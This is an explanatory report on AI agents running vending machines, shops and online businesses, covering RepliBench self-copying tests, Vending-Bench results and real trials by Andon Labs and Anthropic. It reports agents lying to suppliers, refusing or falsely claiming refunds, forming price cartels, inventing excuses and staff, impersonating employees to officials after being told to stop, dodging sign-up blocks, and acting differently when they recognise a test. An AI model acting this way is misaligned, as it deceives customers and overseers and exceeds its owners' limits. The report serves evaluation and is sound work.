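In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether language models could pass an identity check, as part of a broader test of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. Such a system would need money to rent computers, and an identity check could keep it from opening the accounts it needed.

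The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides self-copying into 20 families of tasks, with either 65 or 86 individual tasks (the Institute gives both numbers). The Institute tested seven models in a closed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors.

The best model passed 15 of the 20 families, or 9 of 20 when the Institute counted only the hardest version of each. Passing meant having a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded on 7% of its attempts would pass. This standard makes sense for studying self-copying, since a dangerous system might need to succeed only once, but it is far too low for a shop, where an agent has to charge every customer correctly.

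All seven models failed the identity check. They did much better at handling cryptocurrency and navigating the websites of companies that rent out computers, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. So in 2025, an agent on its own was much closer to taking payments through a stablecoin wallet than through a card processor. The Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help.

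The Institute expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check, so the 2025 result is weak evidence of how agents perform in late 2026. The simulated check was also simpler than Stripe's.

The Institute designed RepliBench mainly to show what models can't do. If a model fails a necessary step, it probably can't copy itself, but a model that passes every step separately might still fail to put them together. The same applies to an agent trying to set up a shop alone. The 2025 failures were good evidence that those models couldn't get a card-processing account without a person, but a later model's success on the simulated check wouldn't prove that it could keep such an account open. An agent that got through with a false identity would also be deceiving the processor, which an honest owner has no reason to want.

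Newer models ran into a bank's identity check in a simulation by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports that six assistants had to recover the price of a canceled train journey after the claims deadline. The simulated passenger told them she wouldn't do anything herself. All six asked her bank for a chargeback and sent 152 messages between them, but none opened a dispute. Much of the correspondence was about verifying her identity, which they couldn't do without her.

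Gemini 3.8 Flash made up excuses for her absence, writing first that she was overseas and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. Vals AI ran each model only once, so the test doesn't show how often Gemini would do this. But an agent that handles a shop's email might invent a similar excuse when Stripe asks for the owner's passport, and Stripe would think the owner had written it.

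### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench is closer to the case of an owner leaving an agent in charge of a shop. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses. In the first version (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*), agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each job was simple, but the agents had to keep doing all of them for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed, for example because the agent forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule, and the agents rarely recovered.

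In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend partly on the weather and the season. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

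In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Andon Labs does not score honesty separately, but its researchers read what the agents wrote and report what they find. It published its latest results in September 2026, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
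| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes, paid very few refunds, and joined price agreements |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, and refused refunds |

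Each average comes from only five or six runs, and the results for a single model vary a lot. Opus 5's balance has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, so its lead over the two models below it may be due to chance.

All of these agents made money, but none ran the business especially well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a person with a good strategy could finish the year with about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

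Running the agent for a simulated year costs $476 in model fees with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. For a business as small as the vending machine, the choice of model could affect profits about as much as a small price increase.

### Refunds that agents refused

Claude Opus 4.6 earned about $8,000 in February 2026, a record at the time. According to Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies in its own review of the year and wrote that it had saved hundreds of dollars. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also reported that Opus 4.6 avoided refunds.

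Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists lying about having paid refunds among the practices the company had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. A customer who is openly refused a refund knows to complain elsewhere, but one who believes the money is on its way may wait weeks before calling the bank.

Opus 4.8 stopped doing this, but refunds became a problem again with Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six games of Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that it ignored complaints that deserved a refund, which suggests the low total wasn't simply due to a lack of valid complaints. Unlike Opus 4.6, it didn't falsely promise to pay.

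The scoring rewards this behavior, since money that the agent doesn't refund stays in its balance. A shop that takes cards also risks chargebacks, but these may not be enough to deter the agent. An uncontested chargeback on the $12 booklet costs the shop $27, so refusing is more profitable than refunding as long as fewer than 44% of the refused customers dispute the charge with their banks. An agent that cared only about its balance would refuse whenever it expected fewer disputes than that.

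An owner can change that by telling the agent to follow a refund policy as well as maximize profit, and can check on the agent by reading some of the complaints.

### Lies to suppliers

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

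Opus 5.5 met that standard on the sixth day of one run. It was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, the price it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price.

In another run, Opus 5.5 took about a fifth off the prices it had actually paid and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for only about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never been charged for.

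The agents told most of these lies to other businesses, and an agent that deceives a wholesaler won't necessarily deceive a shopper. Some people also see bluffing as a normal part of negotiation. But an agent that makes up past prices when negotiating with a supplier could just as easily tell customers that a $12 booklet used to cost $20.

### Price agreements between agents

In the Arena, agents can email one another, and some have done so to fix prices. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Opus 4.6 organized an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. This left customers at that location without a cheaper option.

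Later Claude models varied a good deal:

- Opus 4.8 also fixed prices, though less often than the models before it.
- Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.
- Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its Arena games.
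- Opus 5.5 considered working with its rivals about thirty times and decided against it every time.

Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its partners, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but TechRepublic reports that it later moved toward similar arrangements.

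A single recipe shop is unlikely to control a market. The risk would be greater if many shops sold the same thing and their agents could contact one another, because customers might pay more without any owner suggesting it.

### The instructions or the model

TechRepublic argues that an agent with a hard profit target and no good way to refer problems to a person may learn that complaints and ethical limits don't matter. Vending-Bench closely matches those conditions, because Andon Labs tells the agent to maximize profits and warns it that the company that owns the machine won't help. An agent might behave much better if its owner gave it gentler instructions and answered its questions.

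But the instructions can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra had the same target as the others and earned the most money without lying, so dishonesty evidently wasn't necessary for a high score. Opus 4.8's results had made it seem necessary, because that model behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less.

Owners also can't count on an update to keep the previous model's good behavior. Fable 5 went back to practices that Opus 4.8 had largely given up. Astra and Sol both belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 series, but only Sol lied. In the simulation, a shop that switched from Astra to Sol would save most of its model fees and lose only about 7% of its income, but its agent would be less honest. An owner who has tested how an agent handles refunds should probably test it again after every model change.

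### Models that recognize the test

The agents in these tests may know that their customers aren't real. Manthorpe (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model figured out it was in a simulation. People do things in video games that they wouldn't do in a real shop, and a model might likewise deny simulated customers refunds that it would give real ones. In that case, Vending-Bench would make the model look worse than it is.

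The error could also go the other way, because a model that suspects researchers are grading its honesty might behave better in the test than it would in a business. In RepliBench, some models identified the environment as simulated and refused to complete the task, which would make them look less capable than they were. In Vals AI's refund experiment, Gemini recognized that it was in an experiment after a web form produced an error, and TechRadar notes that this may have affected everything it did afterward.

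Petersson, of Andon Labs, doesn't think the first possibility should reassure anyone. According to TechFeed, he says nobody has established that a model can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as a person can tell a video game from real life. If a model believes misconduct is acceptable in a simulation and mistakes a real shop for one, real customers will lose money.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published findings that the model had broken agreements and left refunds unpaid. Both could be accurate, because Anthropic used standard auditing scenarios while Andon Labs put the model in a competition for money. The Andon Labs result is more relevant to an owner who gives an agent a profit target, because the test was closer to the conditions in the owner's shop.

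Models are probably getting better at recognizing tests. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge quoted in Futurism, says that a few years ago models often didn't realize they were AI, but now have a good grasp of their situation. More realistic simulations might help for a while. Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, argues that the only way to learn what a model will do in the real world is to give it real stock, money and customers. Andon Labs has done this in its own shops.

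### Testing an agent that can charge saved cards

None of these tests measures how often an agent overcharges a saved card, which is the most harmful mistake the recipe shop's agent could make. Agents in Stripe's benchmark paid with test credentials. Customers in Vending-Bench can refuse to buy at the price on the machine, but an agent can charge a subscriber's saved card without giving them that choice.

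A test would need many charges to show that an agent rarely makes mistakes. If an agent makes 200 charges and all are correct, the owner can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 charges without a mistake.

Even those numbers are too optimistic, because they are valid only if each charge is a separate chance to go wrong. When the agent updates the recipe subscription, it chooses one price and Stripe applies it to all 200 customers, so 200 correct charges are evidence of one good decision. A tester would need to watch the agent make hundreds of separate pricing decisions, preferably in different shops.

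Honesty is even harder to establish from so few runs. If a model never misbehaves in its six simulated years, its chance of misbehaving in any given year could still be as high as 39%, at the same 95% confidence level.

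## Trials with real customers: shops run by agents under supervision

Simulated customers do only what a programmer or another model makes them do, so Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. It started in 2025 with small vending machines in company offices, and in 2026 it opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The customers paid with their own money, and after the first trial the agents had little trouble collecting it. The agents lost money mainly by promising goods at absurdly low prices, and people stepped in before the worst of those promises cost anything.

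### A month of sales through Venmo

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which the company ran with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office in spring 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed the shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

The agent had instructions to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change the prices on the iPad. It could also write emails to wholesalers, but without its knowledge they went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

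The founders of Andon Labs expected the agent to study sales figures and pick better snacks, but employees used Slack to order unusual things. Co-founder Axel Backlund explains in Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview from June 2026, that the agent got an account on Venmo, an American payment app, so that people could pay for these orders. One of the podcast's hosts remembers a security camera for checking that people paid.

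For a time, the agent told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. It had to write out the payment details itself, and a language model can produce a plausible account name as easily as the right one. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone lost money this way. If no account had that name, the shop would only have missed a sale, but if a stranger's account did, the customer would have paid for nothing and the shop would have had no payment to refund.

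Bad prices did more damage. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. Employees also talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

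One employee questioned the shop's 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since about 99% of its customers worked at Anthropic. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The agent also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind, although a six-pack sells online for $15. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

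The shop lost money over the month, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business. The company blamed some of the failures on missing tools and some on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made the model too quick to agree to requests.

On 31 March the agent also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out what triggered this behavior.

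### Payment links and a second agent as manager

The second phase ran for several months of 2025, first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks in which it lost money became rare.

One of the agent's new tools created payment links, which let the agent collect payment before ordering goods. Previously, an employee could request a $60 cube, let the agent buy it, and then refuse to pay. Payment links moved the risk to the customer, who now had to trust the shop to deliver the goods or refund the money.

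A payment link also makes it much less likely that anyone will lose money because the agent invented an account. The payment service supplies the web address, and money paid through the link can go only to the account that created it. If the agent copied the address wrongly, the customer would most likely see an error page. But a link doesn't prevent pricing mistakes, so if the agent asks $60 for a cube that cost the shop $80, the shop loses $20.

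Anthropic let the agent collect money without asking anyone but gave it no way to pay for purchases, so it had to go to a person for each one. Similarly, Stripe's default rules require approval for refunds and payouts but not for new charges.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. This agent set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite this manager.

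Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager tended to share the shopkeeper's mistakes. The founders told Latent Space that the manager would start out strict, then agree to an exception after hearing about a customer's difficult situation. An owner who lets one agent approve another's refunds could easily get the same result.

The manager also made at least one arithmetic mistake. In a message that Anthropic published, it gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20, and a gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, about $64 more. Nobody lost money over the mistake, but an agent that calculates an invoice without using a calculator or code could overcharge a customer in the same way.

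Other mistakes could have had legal consequences. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to buy 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. A colleague then told them that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

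### What turned the losses around

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so its results don't isolate the effect of each change, but it believes firmer procedures were among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, the agent answered requests with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second phase, Anthropic instructed it to research both before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the answers were more realistic.

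The procedure worked partly because the agent could now always see what the shop had paid for each item and could compare suppliers in a web browser. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to earn a profit on engraved cubes.

Some of the improvement may also have come from employees growing tired of pressing the agent for discounts. To find new people to challenge the agent, Anthropic had reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try the setups from both phases. They soon found ways to get things for free. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the agent was "quickly manipulated".

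Most of the models in these trials gave away too much. In the simulated vending business, however, newer models such as Opus 5 made money partly by refusing refunds. An owner who installs a current model might therefore find that it gives customers too little, the opposite of Anthropic's problem, and the 2025 results are little help in preventing that.

### Seven machines under watch

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the machines had taken more than $14,000 from over 500 users, or roughly $28 per user. Six language models had run them. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

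Staff read almost every conversation between the agents and their customers. They couldn't also read all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents, so they used other language models to flag obvious misconduct as it happened. To save money, they gave each of these monitors only a short run of messages. That was enough to detect an offensive email, but often not enough to determine whether an agent was being truthful about an order. From time to time, staff gave much longer records to a reasoning model to look for problems that developed more slowly.

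Andon Labs also asked each agent to reflect on its goals every day. Staff also monitored the agents' private notes, which the agents had been told nobody else could see. The staff were looking for deception, attempts to gain power, agents gaming their targets, scams on customers and inappropriate emails.

They found no attempts to resist a shutdown or collect sensitive information from customers. The most common fault was extreme eagerness to please. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer then asked for a thousand times that amount. The agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

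Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, although the shop would have lost real money only as the customer spent the credit. The agent gave away credit instead of issuing refunds, so a limit on refunds wouldn't have prevented this. Anthropic used the same model at the start of its second phase, so the newer model can't be the whole reason its shop recovered.

During the same happy hour, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the prices made financial sense, it wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It estimated that the goods would cost $493,345 and bring in $40. The message also listed the customer's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", though the agent had agreed to take the payment in credit. An owner who relied on that message would have been badly misled about the accounts. The agent eventually canceled happy-hour orders.

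### Invented staff and an impostor

Some agents made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. GPT-5 told Backlund that it used a program to fill an Amazon cart and stop before the final click. No such program existed, but when he doubted the claim, GPT-5 gave the program's name and listed its settings.

Another agent, running on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b, told co-founder Lukas Petersson that a four-person team reviewed every price change. When he asked who they were, the model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't fabricate real names, but then invented four. A customer who questioned a bill and received a similar claim might well believe that people had checked it.

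In another case, someone created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee. The agents could see only a user's name, so one of them took the impostor for the employee and agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody lost any money, because a person still had to complete every purchase. Andon Labs could have prevented the confusion by showing the agent a unique user number, but it hadn't thought of doing so.

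Staff also handled refunds by hand, which caused a problem once when customers asked for refunds while nobody at Andon Labs was responding. After about half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive was writing in capital letters about a "payment apocalypse" and filling its records with useless tasks. Customers of an online shop, unlike these office workers, could dispute the charge with their banks instead of waiting for a person to return.

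By 2026 the agents could buy from Amazon themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash had recently wanted to make a purchase itself and told Claudius to stay out of it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and completed it before reading the message. An approval rule would have stopped the purchase whether or not Claudius read the message in time.

Andon Labs has a stake in agents that need less supervision. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of its startup investor, Y Combinator, describes the company's aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from human involvement "a mirage". The company's 2025 report is more critical of the agents and commits it to keeping a person in charge of high-stakes actions until its controls improve.

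### Bengt's attempt to earn money online

Andon Labs runs Bengt, a version of the vending-machine agent, in its own office, where the company can try ideas faster than at a customer's site. Bengt has an email account, a phone number, a camera, a terminal for writing code and internet access. Petersson said it also had "spending without any limits", though staff watched it closely.

The founders once told Bengt simply to make money, with a target of either $100 or $1,000 (Backlund wasn't sure which in the interview). Bengt immediately signed up for TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, to try to profit from the difference in price. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple image files for $100 each.

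The founders didn't mention any sales from either venture, or any rule or payment provider that stopped them. A lack of demand seems a more likely obstacle. Petersson said the image files weren't "providing any value". Backlund thought an agent could already run an online shop with some extra tools, but that such shops rarely succeed, whoever runs them.

According to Bengt's own website, which is hosted separately from Andon Labs, the agent has handled tungsten cube orders from start to finish, including payment. The site also states that Bengt makes decisions worth less than $100 alone, recommends what to do about those up to $10,000, and passes larger ones on. Bengt gives no sales figures or records to support these claims, and similar agents have invented tools and colleagues. Petersson described Bengt's spending as unlimited, so the $100 limit also appears to be a policy it follows rather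 than an enforced cap.

### A store in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a store selling snacks, books and gifts. The store is run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna a company credit card, and told it to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000. The founders didn't expect the store to make much money. Luna got the store ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

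The store has no price tags. A customer picks up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad and tells Luna what they have chosen, and Luna names a price. Shop! Association, a retail trade group, reports prices of $28 for a mug and $10 for a bar of soap, and says Luna had not made a profit. Customers can decline a price, but without tags they can't see whether Luna quoted the previous customer the same one.

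*On Running a Real Business*, a post from Andon Market replying to skeptics, describes how independently Luna works. In Luna's account, it makes dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders and schedules, most of them without a person, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it isn't sure what to do. The post responded to someone who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's, and Luna's description of its own work is a poor substitute for those logs.

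Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. If Luna sets bad prices, Andon Labs loses money, but the workers still get their wages.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened the café in mid-April 2026 and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Human baristas make the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,660) in the first two weeks.

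Mona found some customers that a vending machine wouldn't have. One man paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, or $3.17 a cup. A startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments are part of the two-week total, they made up more than a quarter of it. The café received the $952 before it had served most of the coffee, so part of that early revenue was for coffee it still owed to people holding codes.

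Daily Sabah later reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in total sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending went on setting up the café, so these figures don't show whether it could cover its running costs.

Mona's purchasing made that harder. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten orders with another supplier in two days, wasting $106 on delivery. The baristas set up a public "Hall of Shame" for its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins.

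Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Staff told it to stop, but it then did the same thing under another colleague's name. PYMNTS doesn't report any penalty, but the employees could have had to answer for statements they never made. A shop that relies on telling its agent not to charge a customer twice has no stronger protection than the instruction Andon Labs staff gave Mona.

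Software developer Simon Willison objected to experiments of this kind because outsiders such as officials and suppliers hadn't agreed to take part. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Andon Labs on a permit application that Mona submitted through a police website. Mona could apply because the site didn't check applicants' identities with BankID, the electronic identification that most Swedish adults use. A payment processor would probably check who was applying.

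### Who held the accounts and paid for mistakes

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs says who holds each payment account. The agents couldn't hold accounts themselves, so the table gives the most likely holder. For the café, that is Vectorview AB, a Swedish company. The café's website names it as the operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

| Trial | Likely account holder | Who could stop a payment | Who bore the losses |
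| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend, first phase | Andon Labs | The customer, or staff who noticed a mistake | Andon Labs, Anthropic or both |
| Project Vend, second phase | Andon Labs | The customer for sales, and a person for purchases | Andon Labs, Anthropic or both |
| The seven machines of 2025 | Andon Labs | The customer for sales, and Andon Labs staff for purchases and refunds | Andon Labs, perhaps with the host companies |
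| Bengt | Andon Labs | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs |
| San Francisco store | Andon Labs | The customer, or Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | Vectorview AB | The customer, or Andon Labs staff | Vectorview AB and Andon Labs |

Customers in every shop had to take a step to pay, whether tapping an iPad, opening Venmo, following a link or standing at a counter, so anyone who disliked the price could walk away. None of the published accounts describes an agent charging a saved card, which the simulations didn't cover either.

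### What friendly customers can't reveal

Most of the office customers knew the shops were experiments, and many enjoyed trying to break them. Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day at some machines. These customers tested the agents' judgment harder than an ordinary shop's would, but they were an easy test for payments. People who trick an office vending machine for fun don't use stolen cards, and if it overcharges them they can complain on Slack to someone who works there. The reports on the trials mention no chargebacks.

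The amounts were also small. If the average payment at the seven machines was $10, the $14,000 came from about 1,400 payments. An error that affects one payment in a thousand would have a one-in-four chance of not appearing in that many payments. Staff might also have corrected some errors before anyone counted them.

Novelty brings in some of the store's and café's customers. Daily Sabah reported that many of the café's visitors were amused by the idea, and someone who came to see an AI manager may forgive a strange order or a high price, or spend more than they would for the coffee alone. Without a similar café run by a person for comparison, it is hard to say whether Mona's sales were good or bad for a new business on that street.

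Supervision also makes the profit figures hard to interpret. Andon Labs' staff reviewed emails, corrected agents and issued refunds, but the company hasn't said how many hours this took or charged all of that time to the shops. The owner of a recipe shop with $4,000 in monthly sales would have to do that work or go without it. An hour a day at $30 an hour would cost about $900 a month, nearly a quarter of sales.

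## Published cases: agents run by founders and hobbyists

Many owners don't want to spend an hour a day supervising an agent. Founders and hobbyists have published accounts of agents that ran small online businesses, some with much less supervision than that. Most of these founders and hobbyists were promoting a product, a service or the experiment itself, and they reported their own sales figures. Although people probably publish their successes more often than their failures, most of these agents earned nothing.

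### Earendel's $880

In February 2026, the owner of an agent called Earendel gave it $50 and challenged it to earn the $750 price of a Mac Mini. The owner described the result on Indie Hackers, a forum for people with small internet businesses, in *I gave my AI agent $50* (2026). Within a week, Earendel had made $880.30 from 26 paid sales.

Earendel began with a free pack of AI prompts on Gumroad. It wrote the prompts, laid them out as a PDF, made the cover and built a website. On the first day 43 people downloaded the pack, and one of them chose to pay, which brought in $3.55. The next day the owner wrote about the experiment on Reddit. More than 200,000 people saw the post, and eight paid for the pack.

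Earendel then made a larger pack with a minimum price of $12. By the fifth day, its total earnings had just passed $25. Over the next two days, buyers paid $150, $77, $57.50 and $50, and the largest sale was $185. Those five payments made up about three-fifths of Earendel's total earnings.

Paying customers gave an average of about $34, nearly three times the minimum price of the larger pack. The owner thinks people were "voting for the experiment" as well as buying a PDF. Earendel's thread about its origins drew 13 times as many views on X as any of its posts about sales figures, which fits that explanation. An ordinary recipe shop couldn't expect customers to pay triple out of interest in its story.

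The owner also approved Earendel's tweets, accepted or rejected its ideas, uploaded files to websites that blocked it, and solved CAPTCHAs. The owner doesn't say whose name was on the Gumroad account, but a person probably supplied the payout details. A person also ordered the Mac Mini.

### Nyx and the accounts it couldn't open

Nyx had less help and made less progress. In *I gave an AI agent $7*, Nyx describes starting with $7 in USDC, a wallet, a browser, email tools and an instruction to build a legitimate business that made money. Nobody had to approve its individual actions. Nyx wrote this account itself, which calls for some caution because agents in Andon Labs' trials invented tools and colleagues.

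Gumroad and Payhip, another marketplace for downloads, both rejected disposable email addresses. Nyx found an email service that Payhip hadn't blocked, opened a seller account and listed two packs of 50 prompts at $12 each. Payhip presumably blocks disposable addresses to keep out spammers, and Nyx got around the block even though its owner had asked for a legitimate business.

Nyx describes both products as live with a Stripe checkout. It also writes that an agent can't receive ordinary money without a human identity, but it doesn't explain whose Stripe account the checkout used. Nobody bought anything, so there was no sale to show whether the checkout worked or where the money would have gone. Nyx also created payment requests in USDC, which it could have received directly.

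After 15 hours, Nyx's pages had about 33 views and no sales, and it still had the whole $7. It couldn't advertise on Reddit, Hacker News or X because it couldn't open accounts there. The lack of an identity therefore kept Nyx from reaching customers as well as from getting a bank account. An anonymous project described in Autonomous Framework's *Cycle #96* had the same problem after its agents had built 25 products, and its post-mortem gives the cause as "identity, not capability".

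### A €10 budget in Germany

Phil Bennett gave his agent a credit card with €10 on it and one week to turn that into €100. The agent had to stay within German law and had no existing audience. According to gary-botlington's *I gave my AI agent €10 and 7 days to make €100*, the agent built a website with Stripe payments and handled German VAT in the first 12 hours.

The agent's first product was a pack of prompts. It dropped the pack within six hours, after feedback that people could ask ChatGPT for the same thing, and offered to review a customer's project for €20 instead. It hadn't made a sale when it wrote its post on the first day. The post doesn't name the holder of the Stripe account, who was most likely Bennett.

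The agent calculated that it needed five sales to reach €100. But its €20 price included 19% VAT, so each sale would leave €16.81 before Stripe's fee. Five sales would leave about €84, with the other €16 owed to the tax office. Bennett might not have noticed the difference until the tax was due.

### Saul's six price changes

Bottleneck Labs, a research group that tests agents in business, gave its agent Saul a Mac mini with full administrator access, a bank account and an iPhone app that was already on the App Store, then told Saul to "grow the business". Saul ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

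Saul changed the app's price six times in 24 hours and ended up giving it away, according to AI Daily Digest (2026). The agent also bought fake metrics and spammed people who had signed up to test the app. It lost $447, gained five users and brought in no new revenue.

Saul changed the price six times in a day. With only five new users that day, it had almost no evidence that one price worked better than another. A human owner would probably have waited longer between changes, but Saul's prompt may have discouraged that. According to 0dev's *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment*, the prompt pushed Saul strongly toward short-term growth.

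Apple normally collects app payments and pays developers their share, so Saul's case is better evidence of how an agent sets prices than of how it handles a payment processor account.

### What people supplied

| Agent | What people provided beforehand | What people did meanwhile | What the agent did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earendel | $50, the agent software and probably the payout details | Wrote the Reddit post, approved tweets, solved CAPTCHAs and uploaded files | Made two prompt packs and a website, and posted on X | $880.30 in seven days |
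| Nyx | $7 in USDC, a wallet, and browser and email tools | Nothing, by the agent's own account | Opened a Payhip account and listed two products | $0 after 15 hours |
| Gary Botlington | A €10 credit card and probably the Stripe account | Not described | Built a shop and replaced its first product | €0 after one day |
| Saul | A computer, a bank account and a finished app | Not described | Changed the price six times, bought fake metrics and spammed testers | $447 loss after 24 hours |

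All four agents started with a person's money and tools. Earendel was the only one with reported earnings, and its owner had shown the experiment to 200,000 people.

Access to payments made less difference than publicity. The agent Jarvis reports in *Day 10* that its owner provided payment processing from the start and asked it to make $500 in 60 days. After ten days it had six products, including a 58,000-word guide priced at $97, and no sales. A group of agents with 21 products on sale made $29 in nine days, according to Operation Talon's *day 9 first sale five ai agents and a dashboard*. The group's owner blames a lack of visitors and has decided that making more products would waste time.

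### Fifty invoices that nobody had asked for

Bottleneck Labs followed Saul's trial with a larger one, in which two agents billed strangers. The group gave seven models 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each had a Mac mini, a Stripe account, an email address and $300 in a bank account.

None of the seven agents earned anything. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that they sent 2,797 unsolicited emails, spent $359.80 from their bank accounts and ran up $2,833.35 in model fees. The fees averaged about $135 per agent per day, roughly what the recipe shop takes in from its 200 subscribers.

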